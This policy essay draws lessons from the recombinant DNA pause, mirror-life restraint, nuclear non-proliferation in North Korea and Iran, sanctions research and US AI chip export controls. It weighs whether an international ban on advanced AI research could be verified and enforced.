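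Commercial pressure is growing, though. In 2025 several American start-ups said they wanted to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease, which many countries forbid. One of them, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding to study whether it could be done safely, about 300 times Genentech's first large investment, before adjusting for inflation. That May, three organizations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. The start-ups do not depend on public grants, so a funding agency cannot stop them as NIH could stop researchers in the 1970s. They could also move to a country with looser rules.

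### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite form. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and strands of DNA, which are useful because the body breaks them down slowly.

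In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so much of the immune defense of people, animals and plants might fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria probably could not digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using much ordinary food, but they could use some nutrients that have no handedness, and engineers could equip them to use others. In the worst case, they would spread through the environment, cause lethal infections in many species, and be impossible to remove.

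The group thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would take a large effort to build. It recommended that nobody create them, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be so dangerous. Work on individual mirror molecules could continue. The signatories included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working toward a mirror cell and stopped.

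The test is stricter than Asilomar's because the group did not think containment was good enough. Laboratories have accidents, and other people could misuse a mirror bacterium once it existed. However, scientists can gather a good deal of evidence without building one. For example, they can expose immune cells to mirror proteins or check which nutrients a mirror bacterium could live on. If the fears are exaggerated, such experiments might show it.

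Formal restrictions have developed slowly. In February 2025 many participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement against creating mirror life, and later that year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Both are recommendations and carry no penalties. A laboratory that ignored them would risk its reputation and probably its public funding, though a rich private backer could replace that funding.

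Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Some want to build a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, because it could produce mirror-image drugs cheaply. But it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. Banning only the finished organism would let researchers approach it step by step. Banning the ribosome would keep the danger further off, but at the expense of possible medicines.

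This restraint has held so far, but it has hardly been tested. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium today, and an organism that would also infect its makers has little appeal as a product or a weapon.

### Why nobody needed inspectors

These pauses required little verification, mainly because academic scientists are rewarded for publishing. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium could have gotten credit for a discovery only by publishing it, which would have revealed the violation. He Jiankui also intended to tell the world what he had done. Military laboratories have more reason to keep their work secret, as do companies that can sell a product without describing every experiment behind it.

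It also helped that few people could do the work. In the early 1970s, laboratories relied on one another for materials, and Boyer's was a major source of the enzyme for splicing DNA. A handful of public agencies provided most of their money. Similarly, only a few groups today have the skills to work on mirror life. More people could do heritable gene editing, because CRISPR is cheap and many fertility clinics could handle the embryos, so restraint there depends more on criminal law.

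Research toward ASI has few of these advantages. The leading companies fund it themselves, keep many of their methods secret and can profit from an advance without publishing it. Governments already regard AI as important to their military power, whereas most paid little attention to recombinant DNA in 1974. A voluntary pause among AI researchers might last some months, as the 1974 pause did, and that could be long enough to negotiate rules. A longer pause would need the inspections and penalties that biologists mostly managed without. It would also need a condition for ending it. The condition that ended the 1974 pause so quickly would be hard to reuse, because AI researchers have no equivalent of a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory.

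## Iran and North Korea: sanctions, withdrawal and the use of force

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is backed by inspections, which biologists managed without, and the UN Security Council can punish countries that break its rules. All members except the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material. North Korea and Iran have been the hardest cases. Other governments have imposed sanctions on both, made deals with both, and bombed Iran. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 nuclear warheads, while nobody has shown that Iran has any.

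### How North Korea left the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. A bomb takes several kilograms. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory at Yongbyon and sent the dust for analysis. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so they could date the separation from the amount of americium in a sample. The samples indicated several separations over three years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two sites where it seemed to have hidden waste from the separations.

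The inspectors had done their job, but they could not force North Korea to open the two sites. When the IAEA demanded access in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the notice period ended.

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor and could have extracted enough plutonium from them for several bombs. The United States prepared to seek UN sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon, but a war could have killed a great many people in South Korea. The two governments instead negotiated the Agreed Framework and signed it that October. North Korea froze operations at its reactor and plutonium plant, and inspectors monitored the freeze. The United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year, two power reactors less suited to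 making bombs, and an easing of sanctions.

The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years, the political scientist Nicholas Miller writes in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). North Korea also never finished two larger reactors it had been building. But it secretly began enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. Miller thinks this violated the spirit of the deal, though he notes that the United States had by then repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised.

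In late 2002 the United States confronted North Korea about its uranium enrichment and stopped oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on January 10, 2003, that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required notice period in 1993. The Security Council expressed concern but took no action. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions on its nuclear program five days later.

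By the end of 2017 the Council had banned most of the country's main exports, including coal and textiles, and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. China and Russia voted for all of these resolutions. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests over the same period. The sanctions were among the toughest the UN has imposed, but the first came almost four years after the withdrawal, when North Korea already had nuclear weapons.

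From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on who was breaking the sanctions on North Korea. Russia ended the panel's work with a veto in 2024. According to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), North Korea was by then supplying Russia with ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and the panel's last report had recorded Russian violations. The sanctions are still in force. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

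### How the 2015 deal with Iran worked

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power plants usually need 3% to 5%, and bombs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share step by step, and the same machines can make fuel or bomb material. Iran says its program is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organized weapons program until 2003.

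In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, in which they lifted many of their sanctions and Iran accepted these limits:

1. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%.
2. For 15 years, it would keep no more than about 203 kilograms of enriched uranium. It sent roughly 11 tons of material to Russia to get below the limit.
3. For ten years, it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. It had installed about 19,000.
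4. Inspectors would monitor its centrifuge production for 20 years and its supply of uranium ore for 25. They could also ask to visit places that Iran had not declared.

Together, these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time needed to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors were in the enrichment plants often enough to notice a violation there within weeks, so other governments would have had most of a year to respond.

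The negotiators also found two ways around a veto. Under the first, if Iran refused to let inspectors into a suspicious site, five members of an eight-member commission could order it to let them in. The commission consisted of Iran, the six other countries and the European Union, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. The procedure could take no more than 24 days. Iran might be able to empty a small workshop in that time, but traces of uranium are difficult to remove.

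The second was known as snapback. Normally any permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Under snapback, any country in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously violating it. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they returned. A Russian veto of that resolution would therefore bring the sanctions back.

This was an excellent design, but it was set to expire on October 18, 2025. It could restore penalties only against Iran, and the deal contained none for the United States.

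### Withdrawal, enrichment and war

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions, although the evidence was that Iran was complying. European governments wanted to preserve the deal, but their companies left Iran rather than lose access to the American market. The United States alone was therefore able to take away most of what Iran had gained from the deal.

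Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in stages. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes the enrichment as a response to the American withdrawal, and the order of events supports that account. In February 2021 Iran ended the inspectors' access to undeclared sites and centrifuge workshops. That April, days after sabotage at its main enrichment plant, it announced that it would enrich to 60%.

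The table compares the deal with the last position that inspectors could establish. Most of the information on that later position comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), but the breakout time is an American estimate from 2024.

| | Under the 2015 deal | By mid-June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 203 kg | 9,875 kg, of which 441 kg at up to 60% |
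| Breakout time | About a year | One or two weeks |
| Access to undeclared sites | Within 24 days | None since February 2021 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | Continuous | None since February 2021 |

Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said the 441 kilograms would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them.

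On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged a visit for June 13. Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on June 22, and the war ended two days later.

### What inspectors could see after the strikes

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. It also drove out the inspectors, who left by the end of June. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with them.

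By the end of February 2026, IAEA inspectors had returned to 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the bombs had missed, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a power plant in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. Iran let no inspectors into the bombed sites, where the enriched uranium had been.

For those, the agency had to rely on commercial satellite pictures. They showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 60%, but not what the vehicles carried. The agency could also see activity at the damaged enrichment plants but could not tell what it was for.

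On February 28, 2026, two days after Grossi attended talks between American and Iranian negotiators, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. Since then, inspectors have visited only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The IAEA's standard is to check uranium this highly enriched every month, but in June it reported that it could say nothing about the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

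The IAEA has never seen the new plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Because uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment to become weapon-grade, a fairly small plant could finish the job.

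Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again, as the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also argues that the United States could use the inspectors' findings to choose targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nothing technical prevents a visit, and accuse Iran of stonewalling (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran benefits from uncertainty about its nuclear program, but its fear is also reasonable, because the first bombs fell on the day of a planned inspection.

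The United States is offering up to $20 million for information about the Iranian program, and Iran also cites this reward as a reason to distrust inspections. Scher recommends rewards for exposing secret AI projects. They might well work, but a government that already expects an attack could treat them as a reason to shut inspectors out.

### What bombing has achieved elsewhere

Israel had bombed nuclear reactors in two other countries before 2025. In 1981 it destroyed Iraq's nearly finished Osirak reactor. Saddam Hussein responded with a much larger secret program, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied the Iraqi side, argues that the attack increased the long-term danger because it made Saddam more determined to get a bomb. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had nearly completed in secret, and Syria is not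 known to have built another.

Two reactors and the Iranian campaigns are too few cases for firm conclusions. Bombing seems to work best when a program depends on one large building that the country would struggle to replace. Syria's program did, but Iraq had other ways to pursue a bomb, and Iran had spread its work over many sites and already had the uranium.

The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) concludes that the war did not destroy the Iranian program. Trump said in November that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale, but nobody outside Iran can say by how long, because they also ended the inspections that would have shown it.

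The draft AI agreement from MIRI allows attacks on data centers as a last resort. An illegal data center is a good target because it is large and expensive, but the results of its work are easier to save than uranium. A state can copy a trained model to another country in advance, and its researchers will remember their methods. Both leading governments would also receive everything the inspectors learned, so a government that feared an attack would have the same complaint as Iran, that inspections give information to potential attackers.

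### Sanctions without monitors

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause at the end of August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the Security Council's 15 votes, and the sanctions returned on September 27, three weeks before the clause was due to expire. The United States had tried to use the same clause in 2020, but most of the Council replied that it had no right to do so after leaving the deal.

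The clause worked as intended, and Iran again faces a freeze on its assets abroad, a ban on arms deals and penalties for missile development. But Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are valid. Russia holds that the resolution behind the 2015 deal expired in October 2025 and that the Council has nothing left to discuss (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)).

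Snapback also revived a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. The UN Secretary-General proposed members, but the Council never approved them. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that had 11 votes in favor, according to the Associated Press in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The American delegate said that the experts would have exposed prohibited dealings between Iran and its partners. Although the negotiators had prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, permanent members could still veto the monitoring of compliance.

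Eight days earlier the IAEA's board had voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. When the board did this in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed a series of sanctions. This time the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the report (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). The inspectors' evidence is at least as worrying as it was 20 years ago, but relations among the great powers have changed.

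Diplomacy has stalled too. In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. American officials said it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and that in exchange the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them (Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). On November 12 Trump declared that the United States did not need a deal. A week later, Reuters still described the two countries as at war.

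### Which countries sanctions deter

The cases of Iran and North Korea are not enough to show that sanctions fail in general, because they include only governments that sanctions had already failed to deter.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested this idea with data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programs, and detailed histories of South Korea and Taiwan. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when the US Congress wrote them into law and the government began to use them regularly. Miller finds that since then, sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons program already under way, but the threat has deterred other states from starting one.

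This is because governments consider the risk of sanctions before they begin a nuclear weapons program. A country that relies on the United States for trade or protection has a lot to lose, so it doesn't start. The governments that go ahead are mostly isolated and have little to lose. Suppose that 20 governments want a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 16 of them, and imposed sanctions stop one of the other four. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of 25%, even though the policy stopped 17 of the 20 governments.

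The history is consistent with the threat of sanctions deterring nuclear weapons programs. Nearly a dozen countries started such programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so over the following decades, according to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller from the time of the study. The NPT also gained members, however, and the Cold War ended. Countries that depend on the United States also tend to have its military protection, so they have less need for a bomb, but many of them had that protection before the late 1970s too. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller reports that dependent states have been less likely to seek nuclear weapons since the sanctions policy began. That timing suggests the threat had an effect of its own, though it cannot rule out other changes in those years as the cause.

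The thesis also identifies an exception to the rule that sanctions come too late. A credible threat can halt an existing program if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan is the clearest example. Bell et al. (2023) list Taiwan, South Korea, Sweden and West Germany among the friendly countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up their programs.

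Jacob (2023), in *Understanding Nuclear Restraint*, is somewhat more optimistic about sanctions after a program has begun. Jacob compared Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran and found that sanctions sometimes played a significant part in ending weapons programs, either by limiting a government's resources or by changing its reasons for wanting a bomb. All four countries scaled back their programs, so the cases can show how sanctions help but not how often. The findings are compatible with Miller's, since sanctions can succeed rarely and still be important in the cases where they succeed.

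### Rewards for keeping the rules

A threat works only if a government can avoid the punishment by complying. Miller argued in 2019 that the United States had neglected to provide this assurance. Iraq dismantled its forbidden weapons programs after 1991, but the sanctions remained and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programs that year, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Iran was complying with the 2015 deal when the United States reimposed sanctions.

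The inequality for deterrence given earlier can show how much this matters. It assumed that honest governments escape punishment. Suppose instead that an honest government suffers the penalty S anyway with probability q. Cheating, with a prize of G and a probability p of getting caught, then fails to pay only if

S > G(1 − p)/(p − q).

With G at 100 and p at 0.9, the required penalty was about 11. If honest governments have a 50% chance of suffering the penalty anyway, it has to exceed 25, and if the chance is 80%, it has to exceed 100. Once that chance is as high as p, no penalty is severe enough to deter anyone.

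An AI agreement would face this problem with countries other than its two leading members. If the United States withheld the chip access that MIRI's draft promises a member over an unrelated trade dispute, that member would have less reason to keep the rules. Miller recommends providing relief promptly and keeping nuclear agreements separate from other disputes, and both suggestions would be easy to apply to an AI agreement.

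### When the violator is the United States or China

Sanctions against most countries would probably work better under an AI treaty than under the NPT. Miller's evidence covers only dependence on the United States, but nearly every country depends on either the United States or China for trade or security. North Korea and Iran have turned to Russia and China for help, but if the United States and China both threatened sanctions, few governments could turn to one for help against the other.

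But those two powers are themselves the most likely violators, because they have the most chips and researchers. Neither depends on another country the way Taiwan depends on the United States. Each has a veto in the Security Council and under MIRI's draft. Sanctions would also hurt whoever imposed them. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own to 125%. Within about five weeks, each had cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points.

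A clause like snapback could prevent either power from using its veto to protect itself. If one power formally accused the other of a violation, specified obligations would lapse after 30 days unless both agreed to keep them. A government could make a false accusation to escape the treaty, but it could also simply leave, as the United States left the Iran deal.

The kind of penalty that would return matters more. Iran faced the return of sanctions that Western countries were willing to enforce by themselves, whereas the most serious penalty available against the United States or China is probably that the other resumes its own research.

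In the earlier example of two rival states, a state that sees a 2% chance of catastrophe gains 78 if it races alone and loses 20 if its rival races too. Suppose the only consequence of getting caught cheating is that the rival starts to race. If the chance of getting caught is p, the average gain from cheating is 78(1 − p) − 20p, which is negative only if p is above about 80%. This assumes the rival can catch up at once. If the cheat keeps a head start, the chance of getting caught must be even higher to deter it. As before, a state that sees a 10% chance of catastrophe has no reason to cheat while its rival holds back.

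The threat to resume research is more credible than the threat of sanctions or bombing, because in both examples a state whose rival is racing does better to race as well. But carrying out the threat ends the ban.

Iran tried to avoid this after 2018 by breaking the limits one at a time and saying it would comply again if the United States did. It could make that offer because a country can dilute enriched uranium or ship it abroad. An AI power that answered a violation with a little forbidden research could delete the models it had trained, but its researchers would still know how to build them.

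## Export controls on AI chips: keeping the means from those outside an agreement

A research ban would also have to restrain states that never sign it. Other governments could hardly punish these states for breaking a promise they never made, but could try to stop them from getting advanced chips. The United States has been trying to do this to China since October 2022. Its export controls are the only attempt in operation to deny a country the means of building advanced AI, and China is about the hardest country to deny them to.

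### Where AI chips come from

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, supplies it with data. Nvidia, the leading designer, owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. To print the finest circuits, a factory needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them.

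With so few suppliers, a country that loses access to one of them may need many years to replace it. The US government can also restrict sales by foreign suppliers, because it claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for selling foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, without an American license, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

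### The American rules in late 2026

The controls have grown since 2022, but not steadily. The table is based on BIS's announcements, accounts by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Date | American action | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Stricter and broader chip controls | Tighter |
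| December 2024 | Controls on HBM | Tighter |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules | Tighter |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction | Looser |
| August 2025 | End of license-free shipments of chipmaking equipment to some foreign-owned factories in China | Tighter |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200, instead of a presumption of refusal | Looser |
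| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips remotely, and licenses for exports to five more countries | Tighter |

The Trump administration has loosened some controls and tightened others. It abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in July 2026 it let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive the chips without a license. In November it began requiring licenses for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling, though companies with American owners are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

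The largest concession was the decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China. Conditions published in the Federal Register limit China to half as many of the chips as American customers receive and require buyers to screen remote users. The think tank IFP estimated that Chinese companies could use these chips to build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones, though training would cost roughly 50% more. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described the shipments as stalled by regulators.

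These reversals would be a problem for a treaty, because a country that expects the rules to loosen can wait. Some controls may soon become harder to reverse. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Congress to write restrictions on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months, and to ban sales of the best lithography machines China can still buy (McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

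### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from the total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents alleged in court cases and press investigations to have gone missing or left legal channels. Epoch AI adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000. The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This gave a median of 700,000.

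Other estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS (2025)). The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But it started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting dealers, so the agreement among the three is only weak evidence that they are right.

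Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, though differences in the two countries' record-keeping might account for some of it.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing capacity in the allegations. In one, the Justice Department charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centers, and nobody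 has proved where the rest went. The plea deal in a much smaller case, involving the company Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China.

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in public for the first time that smugglers were taking the company's chips to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken the rules. He also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any chips, which the Justice Department is also investigating (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

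Senators did not learn how many chips had gone missing. McGuire blames a system that leaves much of the enforcement to private companies. The October 2023 rules barred sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a new Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days later. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Nvidia's customers kept supplying it.

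Fines may also be too small. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports worth about $126 million. The legal maximum was twice the value of the goods. Smuggled chips can sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so before costs the smuggler gains between half the price and the full price. By the formula given earlier for cheating discovered too late to stop, a fine of twice the price deters smugglers only if the chance of getting caught is above 25% at the lower markup, or 50% at the higher one. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of smuggling is detected. Prison sentences also deter smuggling, but mainly by people whom American police can reach.

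### Renting chips and copying models

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models in data centers there and planned to take the models home (Fortune (2025)).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that the supplier knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies. Data centers already providing that much have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule calls AI "super intelligence" because a presidential order changed the government's term, but it covers ordinary AI chips.

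According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US rule treats computing as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data center or several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is 47 times the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. By the draft's arithmetic, 760 H100s could reach its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The American threshold may be low enough to hold back companies that want to train leading models, but it is far too high to enforce a research ban.

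Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, can transfer capability without anyone moving or renting a chip. In their September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since late 2024. The companies allegedly reached the models through resellers that concealed who the users were. The agencies say that distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

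The advisory is an accusation by one side, and some of its details look wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The November investigation by Reuters is better evidence for the general charge. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs, partly to make up for the shortage of chips. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had replied to earlier accusations by saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

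If a treaty froze development, outsiders could still distill existing models but would have no newer ones to copy, which would limit how far distillation alone could take them. Outsiders would still pose some risk, because today's best models can already design AI experiments.

### Did the controls slow China or help Huawei?

Critics of the controls argue that Washington gave Huawei a protected market by keeping Nvidia out of China. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production will grow from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million over the same period. China's government restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after the United States allowed sales of the chip again, so it apparently values independence from American suppliers more than quick access to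 their chips.

But Huawei remains far behind. Its best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to make 23 million. Memory is the main bottleneck this year, and only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Many of the others depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC does.

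Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

The evidence suggests that the controls have slowed China so far. They probably brought Huawei more customers, but restrictions on equipment and memory have kept it from making enough chips to supply them. The critics' argument is therefore a better reason to sell China finished chips than to sell it chipmaking machines. However, nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and China was already subsidizing its chip industry before 2022.

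For a research ban, the number of chips China has matters more than its position relative to the United States, because an industry years behind Nvidia can still supply a great deal of forbidden research. Huawei may produce 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, enough for 55,000 clusters of 16. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

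A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to use them more efficiently. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes how Chinese companies adapted by finding more efficient ways to run their models. If the shortage led to more efficient training methods too, export controls would encourage some of the research that a treaty was trying to stop.

### What a coalition with China could control

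The United States cannot close the market for smuggled chips in China, where selling them is legal. Reporters have found dozens of dealers there, some advertising online. The research group C4ADS found 56 restricted chips listed in Chinese universities' purchasing records over about six months (C4ADS 2026). If the Chinese government wanted to stop this trade, it could prosecute the dealers and compare its customs records with Malaysia's.

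China could also monitor Huawei, SMIC and its memory makers, which the United States cannot do through its own rules. These companies are the most important source of AI chips outside the American-controlled supply chain, so if China monitored them, a country cut off from Nvidia would have no comparable supplier. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so the two governments would have more than four-fifths of it on their own territory.

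The controls would also be easier to maintain if China joined the agreement, because it would no longer be a source of retaliation. After earlier American restrictions, China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis, the US commerce secretary said that Nvidia had to resume sales to China to restart those shipments.

Such a coalition could probably keep an outsider from building a large data center, as MIRI argues. Small clusters would be much harder to prevent. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $268,000 each on average. At 2025 prices, two shipments of that value could contain 16 H100s, enough for a good deal of research. Chips that had disappeared before the agreement began would remain available, as would published methods and any models outsiders had already copied.

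Export controls would also do little to stop a secret project in the United States or China, since either country could divert chips from its own companies without smuggling any across a border.

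## What separates the bans that held from those that were broken

The table compares the earlier cases with the proposed ban on AI research steps. Its entries on what a secret violator could expect to gain are judgments, since nobody has measured those gains.

| Forbidden step | Visibility | Who could take it | Gain from secret cheating | Penalty | When the ban ends | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
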